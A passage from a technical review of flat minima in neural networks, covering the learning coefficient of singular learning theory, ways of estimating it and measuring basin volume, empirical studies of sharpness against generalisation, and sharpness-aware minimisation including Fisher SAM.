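The share is 0.129 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.019 for ε = 10⁻⁶. At an ordinary minimum with two weights, the same reduction in ε would shrink the volume a hundredfold, but here it shrinks less than sevenfold. The formula has κ = 1/2 and m = 2, because a and b both attain the smallest value. At a = 1, b = 0, which gives the same predictions, κ is also 1/2 but m is 1, so the crossing of the two flat lines adds only a logarithmic factor to the volume.

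Half the rank of F equals κ = 1/2 at a = 1, b = 0, but it is 0 at the origin. Counting non-zero eigenvalues therefore makes the origin look simpler than it is.

### What the theory predicts

For a Bayesian with n training examples, the negative log evidence of a region around a minimum θ* is approximately

n × loss(θ*) + κ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

In a regular model, κ log n equals (d/2) log n, the term from the description-length calculation. Laplace's approximation is unreliable when H has zero eigenvalues. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove the matching result for description length: if the model can represent the true distribution, some code has excess length κ log n to leading order.

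Among regions with equal training loss, the one with the smallest κ eventually has almost all of the posterior probability. If the losses differ, the region with the most posterior probability can change as data accumulate, which researchers call a phase transition. Suppose one region has κ = 50 and another has κ = 60 but a loss lower by 0.001 per example. The first has higher evidence up to about 117,000 examples, where 10 log n equals 0.001n, and the second has higher evidence after that.

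The theory also predicts that, when the model can represent the true distribution, Bayesian predictions on new data have an average loss about κ/n above the lowest possible. In a regular model this excess is d/(2n), as in the classical estimate. The generalisation gap is different from this excess loss, and in Watanabe's theory it depends on another quantity, the singular fluctuation.

A function can have a low learning coefficient without being simple in itself. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 for the identity but only 1/16 for the table, because far more values of w give a function close to the table. Whether low coefficients favour functions that generalise therefore depends on the architecture.

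### Estimating the learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate κ from how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around a trained solution θ*. They draw weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²),

where β = 1/log n and γ sets the strength of the pull towards θ*. Their estimate is

κ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss(θ*)).

When the loss rises along a single direction as x^(2k), its average rise without the pull is exactly 1/(2k·nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to κ, 1/(2k). Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples the weights by taking small gradient steps on batches of data and adding random noise to each step.

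They tested the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear functions. Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. The estimates matched the formula closely in several hundred random networks, which had from about a thousand to 100 million weights. However, the formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the minima, so the true value at the minimum tested could be higher.

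When the image classifier ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the local learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. Each of these settings could have affected the estimates and the accuracy separately. Lau and colleagues write that it is unknown whether the coefficient's link with generalisation still holds outside the Bayesian setting.

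The formula can give the wrong value even with perfect sampling. Suppose we sample from the square around a = b = 0 with probability density proportional to e^(−nβ × loss), without the pull. The formula gives about 0.35 with 10,000 examples and about 0.41 with a million, although κ is 0.5. The logarithm in the volume causes this error, and its effect fades very slowly as the number of examples grows.

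The pull causes another problem. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures λᵢ, the estimate is

½ Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ/(nβ)),

which is half the soft rank, with γ/(nβ) in place of the weight-decay strength. The estimate then depends on how many curvatures exceed an arbitrary threshold. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 for the Pythia language models, which puts the threshold at 10. Their estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and they list these unrealistic values as a serious problem. The high threshold may be part of the reason, along with short sampling runs of 100 or 200 steps.

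Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks whose local coefficients they knew exactly. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima, but its estimates were consistently too low at the most singular ones. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, many runs diverged. Versions that adapt the step size for each weight were less sensitive to the initial step size setting, but they overestimated the coefficient at typical minima. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. They don't apply here because the loss of a network with N linear layers is a polynomial of degree 2N.

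The estimates may still be useful for comparing similar networks. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and recorded how many rounding levels were needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98. But both quantities rise during training, so a strong correlation within one run could reflect their shared trend. If the theory is to explain the rounding results, the estimates' absolute values can't be right, because a coefficient of a few hundred, spread over billions of weights, would allow far less than one bit per weight.

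### Measuring volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. They want the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in a region around the trained network where the average KL divergence from its predictions stays below 0.01 nats. They move away from the trained weights in random directions and find the distance in each direction at which the divergence reaches this limit. In d dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the dth powers of these distances.

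For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1 in 10^12 per weight. Since a 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits, either the trained weights lie far outside the initial distribution or the estimate is much too low.

Scherlis and Belrose expect a volume estimated from random directions to be too low, because these directions rarely line up with the longest parts of the region. In a quadratic valley with many weights, the distance to the region's edge in a random direction depends on the trace of F, but the true volume depends on the log determinant. If there are a million weights, and the curvature is 1 in half of the directions and 0.0001 in the other half, a typical random direction gives a volume about 850,000 orders of magnitude too small, and taking more samples hardly helps.

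They therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for doing so. The method almost never overestimates the volume by much, so a larger estimate is better. In a network with 4,810 weights, using the Fisher matrix to choose the directions barely improved the estimate, but using only the diagonal of the Hessian improved it greatly. They found this surprising and suggest that the region may not extend furthest in the directions with the least curvature at the centre.

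The estimated volume scaled roughly as ε^(d/2) with the divergence limit ε, as at an ordinary minimum. This appears to conflict with the much lower learning coefficients that others have measured. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the cause is either their use of KL divergence in place of the training loss or the Gaussian distribution of initial weights. The method itself could also produce this result, because a random direction almost always has some component along a sharp one. The distance to the region's edge then grows as √ε and its d-th power as ε^(d/2), even if the region's true volume follows a different law.

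The search also covers only weights connected to the centre by a straight line that stays inside the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that this underestimates the volume of curved regions, and that rescaling the layers may change the estimate.

Volume did distinguish two image classifiers that Scherlis and Belrose trained on CIFAR-10. One was a normal network with 3.4 million weights, and the other was a "poisoned" version that also learned to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller estimated volume, although its volume had been larger for much of training. Poisoning forces a network to learn something extra, so the result doesn't show that volume can predict the smaller differences in generalisation between normally trained networks.

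### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes a posterior-weighted average over all settings of the weights, but gradient training produces a single setting. The two would be related if training tended to end in each region with probability proportional to the region's posterior probability. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably not strictly true. The noise in gradient descent is stronger in sharp directions, so even in a quadratic valley the weights don't settle into the Bayesian distribution. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that training ends in different regions with probabilities roughly proportional to their volumes.

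In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied the question in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime p, with 100 random starts. The estimated coefficient, computed from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy improved. The trace of the Hessian followed the same course at first, but once accuracy had levelled off, it began to rise while the coefficient continued to fall. They interpret this to mean that the network has fewer constrained directions, but each is sharper.

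Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising one with a low coefficient. Their formulas don't establish this order. With the experiment's values of p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for memorisation gives at most 27,136, while the one for generalisation gives 80,896. The two values aren't directly comparable because the first formula treats the hidden layer as fixed. The generalising solution could have a lower coefficient if it effectively used fewer than about 340 of its units, which the paper allows for but doesn't measure. They acknowledge that a complete theoretical link between the Bayesian posterior and gradient training is still missing.

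### An argument about basin broadness

In an online discussion of why interest in "basin broadness" had faded, one participant argued for studying the Jacobian of the network's outputs or the neural tangent kernel directly, rather than the Hessian, because the Hessian mixes the Jacobian with derivatives of the loss, which mostly depend on how far each prediction is from its label. The participant allowed for exceptions, such as the function abx at a = b = 0, where the Jacobian is zero.

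A defender of singular learning theory replied that the intuition about broad basins is roughly correct, but that second derivatives can't express it because they don't distinguish a loss of w⁴ from one of w⁶, while the learning coefficient does. The defender conceded that real training isn't Bayesian, but maintained that the Bayesian quantities are still highly relevant.

These are different objections. Eigenvalues discard information that the Jacobian contains, such as which inputs a change in the weights affects. The learning coefficient doesn't restore that information, because it is a single number. It does describe the exceptions, where the Jacobian vanishes and higher-order terms determine the volume.

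The reply also claimed that the theory's predictions already hold with about 200 examples, which may be true of small models but can't be true in general. If a direction has curvature 0.001, moving a distance of 1 along it raises the total loss on 200 examples by only 0.1 nats. The direction is therefore hard to tell from an exactly flat one using those examples, although it adds 1/2 to κ. Large networks can have many such directions, so the size of their small eigenvalues matters as well as the number of zero eigenvalues.

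## Do flatter networks perform better on new data?

Researchers have trained many networks without aiming for flatness and checked whether the flatter ones do better on new data. The flatter networks often do better when the networks differ only in batch size, but the relationship can weaken, disappear or reverse when they differ in other ways.

### Large and small batches

The 2016 experiment by Keskar and colleagues set off this line of research. They found that large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy. A gradient computed from a small batch is a rough estimate of the full gradient, and they proposed that its random errors push the weights out of sharp valleys and towards flatter ones. According to *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), they also found that the drop in accuracy remained even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. Small batches also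 took the weights farther from their starting point, so batch size affects distance travelled as well as sharpness.

Later experiments cast doubt on batch size itself as the cause of the drop in accuracy. With the same number of passes through the data, batches ten times as large allow a tenth as many weight updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes evidence that the drop comes from this shortage of updates and disappears when training makes up for it. Researchers who scaled the learning rate with the batch size, and raised it gradually at the start of training, trained networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy.

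An early counterexample came from regularisation, which discourages overfitting. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H in a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches led to larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues would predict. But the regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than the unregularised ones and still generalised better.

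### A test on thousands of networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* compared more than 40 measures on a much larger scale. It varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, depth, width, the optimiser, and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Using three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached about 0.01. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. The study defines the generalisation gap as the difference in error rate, not in log loss.

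The study computed Kendall's rank correlation in two ways: over all pairs of networks, and over only the pairs that differ in a single setting, averaged across the seven settings. The second version gives less credit to measures that only track one influential setting. For example, a measure that reflected a network's depth perfectly but was otherwise random would score 0.362 on the first version and only 0.11 on the second.

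| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness combined with the weight norm | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |

Sharpness measures did best overall. The best one had a correlation of 0.484, which means that the flatter network had the smaller generalisation gap in about 74% of pairs. It worked well when depth, learning rate or weight decay varied (0.82, 0.76 and 0.74) but poorly when dropout varied (0.15). The Fisher–Rao norm, the only measure in the table based on the Fisher matrix F, did little better than chance across all pairs, and mostly ranked networks of different depths in the wrong order (−0.55).

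The successful sharpness measures are the inverse of how far the weights can move before the training error reaches 10%. At that error the weights are well away from the minimum, so these measures do not measure curvature at a point.

Flatness and the gap could be correlated because a training setting makes a network flatter and the flatness then reduces the gap, or because the setting affects both separately, in which case flatness explains nothing. To help tell these apart, the study kept up to two settings constant and calculated how much each measure still reduced the uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed about 5% of the uncertainty, more than the other measures did. However, at least five settings could still vary and affect flatness and the gap separately.

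Averages can also hide failures, so *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked at the worst case. It calculated how often a measure and the generalisation error moved in opposite directions in each environment, meaning a particular change in training conditions. A measure that is always right in nine environments and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of 10%, but it can't be a general explanation. No measure was reliable in every environment across CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although some did well in 90% of the SVHN environments.

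### The edge of stability

The learning rate is an important confounder because it limits how sharp a solution can be. Near a minimum, the loss along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ₁ is about ½λ₁x², where x is the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηλ₁)x.

If λ₁ is above 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1. Each step then moves the weights across the valley to a higher point on the other side, so training can't settle there. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit on λ₁ is 20.

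In full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue rises to this limit and then stays there. Huang and Deng call the rise "progressive sharpening" and the state that follows "edge of stability". Training doesn't diverge, because the growing oscillations make the third-order terms of the loss significant, and these terms push the weights towards lower curvature.

The two-weight model shows that the flatness produced by a larger learning rate may have little to do with generalisation. Suppose 73.1% of the labels are 1 and training starts near (10, 0.1), where the largest eigenvalue is 19.7. With a learning rate of 0.15, the stability limit is 13.3, so the weights oscillate and gradually become more balanced until the eigenvalue falls to about that value. With a learning rate of 0.2, it falls to about 10. The second solution is flatter, but both predict a probability of 0.731 and have the same loss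 on new data.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, looked for the same separation in real networks. They mostly trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy. They repeated each setting with several random starts. They tested dropout on a network with two hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They also tested batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard mean and variance within a batch.

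| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue of H | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and small batch size raised in proportion | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Dropout raised from 0.1 to 0.7 | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added | Changes little | Rises at high learning rates, falls at low ones |

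With batches of 5,000, the largest eigenvalue was close to 2/η, as the theory predicts for nearly full batches. Only the first row fits the idea that a lower eigenvalue improves generalisation. Someone who varied the learning rate only with small batches would find a clear correlation and could easily mistake it for causation.

Kaur and colleagues also considered whether flatness helps only once the largest eigenvalue is low enough. But some networks trained with small batches were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues. Huang and Deng point out that mini-batch training usually ends in flatter regions than full-batch training at the same learning rate, because gradient noise is strongest in sharp directions. They see this as support for the flat-minima account. It supports the claim that training favours flat regions, but when the eigenvalues were similar, small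 batches must have improved accuracy in some way other than by lowering the eigenvalue. Kaur and colleagues caution that their findings concern the largest eigenvalue and needn't hold for other measures, such as the trace.

### Transformers and fine-tuned networks

Rescaling the weights also changes the largest eigenvalue, so a better measure might have given a better result. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues therefore used adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). In their main ImageNet tests, they searched for the highest rise in loss from changing all the weights, each by up to 0.2% of its size. They repeated the measurements after dividing the logits by their standard deviation, which stops a network from looking flat merely because it is confident.

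They tested two hypotheses. The stronger is that sharpness correlates closely with test performance. The weaker is that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. The rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues does not refute the weaker hypothesis.

Their first set was 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Its correlation with sharpness was close to zero when the logits were normalised. Without normalisation the correlation was negative, so flatter networks tended to have higher error. With normalised logits, the networks formed two clusters by sharpness, depending on whether they were trained with dropout or a related technique, but the clusters did not differ consistently in test error.

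The second set contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model first trained to match images with captions. All but the original had been fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the versions with the lowest error on ImageNet. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, sharper versions did consistently better. The learning rate may explain this, because a high rate leads to flatter solutions but also overwrites more of the features CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features help with unfamiliar images. In other experiments a high rate improves generalisation, so lower sharpness can accompany better or worse performance.

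The third set contained 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 50 used the same training settings, so the settings couldn't cause a correlation. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the examples. On one test of shortcuts in reasoning, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04. With 50 networks, the rank correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by about 0.1, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

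These networks were larger than those in earlier studies, and many had not fitted their training data completely. To check whether this mattered, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation, and some had the same test error although their sharpness differed tenfold.

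They doubt that any one definition of sharpness can work for all data, and illustrate this with a regression model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable scaling of the steps, average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter on average than (½, ½, ½, ½), with a sum of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, with a maximum of 1 against ½. The first kind of solution is likely to generalise better if only a few inputs matter, and the second if all of them matter equally, so which definition is useful depends on the data.

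### When pooling reverses a correlation

The ResNet result is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each of several groups weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) shows the paradox clearly in convolutional networks. The paper derives an exact formula for the trace of the Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights, where the Hessian equals F, and uses it to build a version of relative flatness.

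They trained 20 ResNet-18s with each of four kinds of data augmentation. In the table, higher values of the measure mean sharper solutions.

| Augmentation | Generalisation gap | Measured sharpness | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Cropping and flipping | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen changes) | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup (blends of two images and their labels) | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.73 |

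Within each group, flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps. But the networks trained without augmentation were the flattest and had by far the largest gap. Part of the reason may be that confident predictions shrink this measure of sharpness, just as they shrink F, and augmentation makes the training images harder to fit confidently.

Taleghani and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.76 between the measure and the gap across 84 ResNet-18s that differed in optimiser (stochastic gradient descent with momentum or AdamW), learning rate, batch size and seed. Stochastic gradient descent gave flatter solutions and smaller gaps than AdamW at every learning rate, so the difference between optimisers probably accounts for some of the correlation. The correlation was weaker in two other architectures, at 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16.

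Their definition also omits the terms of relative flatness that involve pairs of different classes. As a result, adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the shortened measure, even though it leaves the probabilities and the full measure unchanged.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern with three measures of sharpness, including relative flatness and a version of the Fisher–Rao norm. They trained ResNet, VGG and transformer networks on the CIFAR datasets and TinyImageNet, using the same random seeds with and without regularisation. Weight decay, augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation often improved accuracy, calibration and resistance to corrupted images, even though they often made the networks sharper. Flatness was associated with a small generalisation gap among unregularised networks, but not among those trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware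 minimisation.

They interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex a function the network has learned. In a simpler experiment, they moved two classes of points closer together, so the network needed a more precise boundary between them. Solutions became sharper even when they classified new points perfectly, so sharpness can reflect the difficulty of the task rather than memorisation of the training data. In the image classifiers, though, confidence is a competing explanation, because F stays larger if regularisation keeps a network from becoming very confident on its training images. Their printed formula for the Fisher–Rao norm also differs from √(θᵀFθ), since it uses the loss gradient for the training labels and doesn't square the product of that gradient with the weights.

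*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (October 2026) separated some of these influences by varying one factor at a time. When batch size varied, sharper networks had larger generalisation gaps, as expected. Among 20 ResNet-20s with the same batch size but different seeds, sharpness and the gap were not correlated. A sample of 20 has an 80% chance of revealing a true correlation of 0.6, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. When the optimiser varied, the relationship could reverse. In one comparison, plain stochastic gradient descent gave the smallest gap, even though its largest eigenvalue was 960 to 1,097, against 158 to 202 for the alternatives.

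### Combining sharpness with complexity

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the weights have moved, a measure of complexity, as well as on sharpness, so perhaps sharpness predicts generalisation poorly only because it is half of the explanation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (June 2026). Earlier studies had added or multiplied the two quantities in a fixed formula. Cheng and colleagues instead checked whether a network that is both flatter and less complex than another has the smaller generalisation gap, which requires no such formula. The failure rate is the share of such pairs in which the flatter, less complex network has the larger gap. It would be about half if the two measures were uninformative.

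They combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. Two of the complexity measures matter most here. The weight norm is the length of the vector of all the weights. The function norm is the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit. It depends only on the network's outputs, so reparametrising the network doesn't change it.

All the sharpness measures scale changes by the size of each weight. Two measures, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of SHS, where S is the diagonal matrix of weight sizes, describe infinitesimal changes. The other two use finite changes. One of these, the finite-scale trace, multiplies each weight by 1 + σu, where u is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and divides the average rise in loss by σ². As σ approaches zero, this approaches half the trace of SHS. In the main results σ is 0.5, so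 a typical weight changes by a large fraction of its size.

In each setting, Cheng and colleagues fixed the dataset, architecture and optimiser and varied the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. They kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per setting. The table gives failure rates for the trace in seven of the settings. "Tiny" means infinitesimal changes and "large" means σ = 0.5.

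| Network | Weight norm, tiny | Weight norm, large | Function norm, tiny | Function norm, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
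| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% |

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, paired with the weight norm, larger changes to the weights cut the failure rate from 49.5% to 3.4%. The size of the change usually mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, for example, the largest eigenvalue had failure rates of 59.0% for tiny changes and 5.6% for large ones, and the trace had similar rates of 61.0% and 3.0%.

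Sharpness on its own showed the same effect. In their main comparison of single measures, Cheng and colleagues report the share of pairs put in the wrong order for eight settings. The infinitesimal trace got more than half of all pairs wrong in six of them, and the finite-scale trace did better in all eight. For the vision transformer, the share fell from 84.8% with the infinitesimal trace to 26.6% with the finite-scale trace.

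Some of the gain from combining two measures comes from setting aside the pairs on which they disagree. In ResNet18 without batch normalisation, the finite-scale trace was wrong on 19.1% of pairs and the function norm on 16.2%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.1% of pairs and both right on 67.8%, which would give a failure rate of 4.4% where they agree. The observed rate was 1.5%, so the two measures do seem to complement each other, but together they can't rank the pairs on which they disagree.

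The function norm's success may also have little to do with flatness. Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in log loss, so if two networks make the same decisions on new data, the one with larger logits usually has the larger gap. The function norm alone ranked networks better than the finite-scale trace alone in five of the eight settings.

### What larger changes mean for the Fisher matrix

F describes only infinitesimal changes, so these results are evidence against using it alone as a predictor. Cheng and colleagues computed curvature from the loss rather than from F, but F and H have the same trace in a ReLU network without normalisation layers, because each logit is piecewise linear in any single weight. The 49.5% failure rate for ResNet18 without batch normalisation therefore also applies to the trace of F when it is scaled by weight size in the same way.

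In the two-weight model, flatness measured with infinitesimal changes can be a poor guide to the effect of larger ones. Suppose all the labels are 1, and compare a = b = √5, where the predicted probability is 0.993, with a = b = 3, where it is 0.9999. The trace of SFS is 0.332 at the first setting and 0.020 at the second, so by this measure the more confident model is about seventeen times flatter. The second-order formula predicts that noise with σ = 0.5 will raise the loss by an average of 0.042 at the first setting and 0.0025 at the second, but the actual rise is about 0.13 at both. The formula underestimates the rise because the logistic function is almost level near a confident prediction, while large changes to the weights reach the region where it is steep.

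KL divergence itself doesn't have this limitation, because one can calculate it for changes of any size. When a network gives nearly all its probability to the correct labels, the divergence from its original predictions to its perturbed ones is close to the rise in training loss. The finite-scale results therefore probably hold for KL divergence, though not for its second derivative. Other measures based on F may still predict generalisation. The soft rank predicted the gap well in the small networks of Shoham and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it. Goddard and Schwab, in *Towards measuring generalization performance of deep neural networks*, report that a measure based on F predicts generalisation across a range of settings, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

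Larger changes did not help everywhere. In WideResNet without batch normalisation, they raised the failure rate with the function norm from 27.7% to 31.3%, and none of the sixteen combinations did well. In the vision transformer without layer normalisation, they worsened the results with the weight norm. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether these networks need better measures of sharpness and complexity or some third factor.

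Pooling networks from different settings can hide such failures as well as create them. When Cheng and colleagues combined 223 networks from six settings, including WideResNet without batch normalisation, the finite-scale trace and the function norm had a failure rate of only 2.7%. Most pairs in the combined set come from different architectures or datasets, where the differences in the gap can be large and easy to predict. The low overall rate is therefore weak evidence that the measures can be used to choose between two versions of the same network, the choice that someone training a network usually faces.

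## Does training for flatness improve generalisation?

In studies of existing networks, a setting such as the learning rate can affect both flatness and performance on new data. Researchers can rule this out by training the same network twice, with the same data and settings, and adding a term that penalises sharpness to one run. If the runs differ in nothing else, the added term caused any difference in test accuracy.

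A sharpness penalty may improve generalisation for reasons other than flatness. It can also shrink the weights, change how confident the predictions are, or slow the learning of mislabelled examples. Researchers usually tune the penalty's strength too, which gives the penalised network an advantage over a baseline with fewer settings to tune. Flatness is a convincing explanation only if the penalty did make the network flatter and other ways of making it equally flat improve generalisation about as much.

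### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Instead of the loss at the current weights, SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of loss(θ+δ).

Finding the highest loss exactly would take too long, so each training step uses an approximation:

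1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of examples.
2. Move to θ + ρg/‖g‖, where the loss is highest to first order.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

Each SAM step takes two gradient computations instead of one, so Foret and colleagues allowed the runs without SAM up to twice as many passes through the data. The table gives some of their test error rates.

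| Network and data | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with heavy regularisation, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 80% of training labels randomised | 73.8% | 22.1% |

SAM also made the solutions flatter. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1 with it.

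The theory behind SAM only partly explains its success. The PAC-Bayes bound that motivates the method concerns the loss averaged over the whole training set. In practice, SAM finds a separate worst step for each batch, or for each smaller group of m examples. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy, and that sharpness measured on small groups predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness measured on the whole training set.

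Small groups change what SAM penalises. When each group is a single example (m = 1), the worst step raises the loss on an example with gradient gᵢ by about ρ‖gᵢ‖. SAM therefore penalises the average length of the individual gradients, even at a minimum, where those gradients average to zero. The average of their squared lengths is the trace of C, which depends on the prediction errors as well as the curvature.

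SAM can also flatten a solution without improving it. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, but near a minimum each SAM step shrinks it by a fraction of about 2ηρ²p(1−p), where η is the learning rate. SAM therefore moves the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), and the top eigenvalue falls from 19.7 towards 0.393. Both minima give the same predictions. Conversely, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often improved test accuracy while making networks sharper on other measures.

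### Replacing the ball with an ellipsoid

SAM measures steps by their Euclidean length, which is why it distinguishes between (10, 0.1) and (1, 1). Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, measure them by how much they change the predictions. They look for the highest loss within a limit on the average KL divergence, which for small steps becomes

δᵀFδ ≤ γ².

(They omit the factor of ½, which only rescales γ.) This region is an ellipsoid, long in directions that barely change the predictions. To first order, the worst step within it is

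δ = γF⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g).

In Fisher SAM, the inverse of F lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in sharp ones. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes the method as a special case of Riemannian SAM, which allows any metric. According to *Monge SAM* (2025), Fisher SAM is invariant to reparametrisation but works only for models that output probabilities.

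The drawback of this invariance is that, to second order, exact Fisher SAM penalises all minima where H = F equally. At any such minimum, a step with δᵀFδ = γ² raises the loss by ½δᵀHδ = ½γ², however sharp the minimum is. Any benefit therefore has to come from steps large enough for higher-order terms to matter, from differences between H and F, or from the approximations used in practice.

Those approximations are severe. The algorithm keeps only the diagonal of F and replaces each entry with the square of the corresponding entry of the batch gradient, fᵢ = gᵢ². The gradient is computed with the true labels, so the estimate is closer to C than to F. The algorithm also squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squares of each example's gradient. For 128 independent gradients with a mean of zero, this makes the result on average 128 times too small.

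In their experiments, Kim, Li and colleagues also replace the inverse of each entry with 1/(1 + ηfᵢ). Here η is a separate setting, not the learning rate, and is usually 1. If a gradient of length 1 is spread over a million weights, a typical gradient entry is 0.001 and this factor is 0.999999, so the ellipsoid is almost a ball and the algorithm is almost ordinary SAM.

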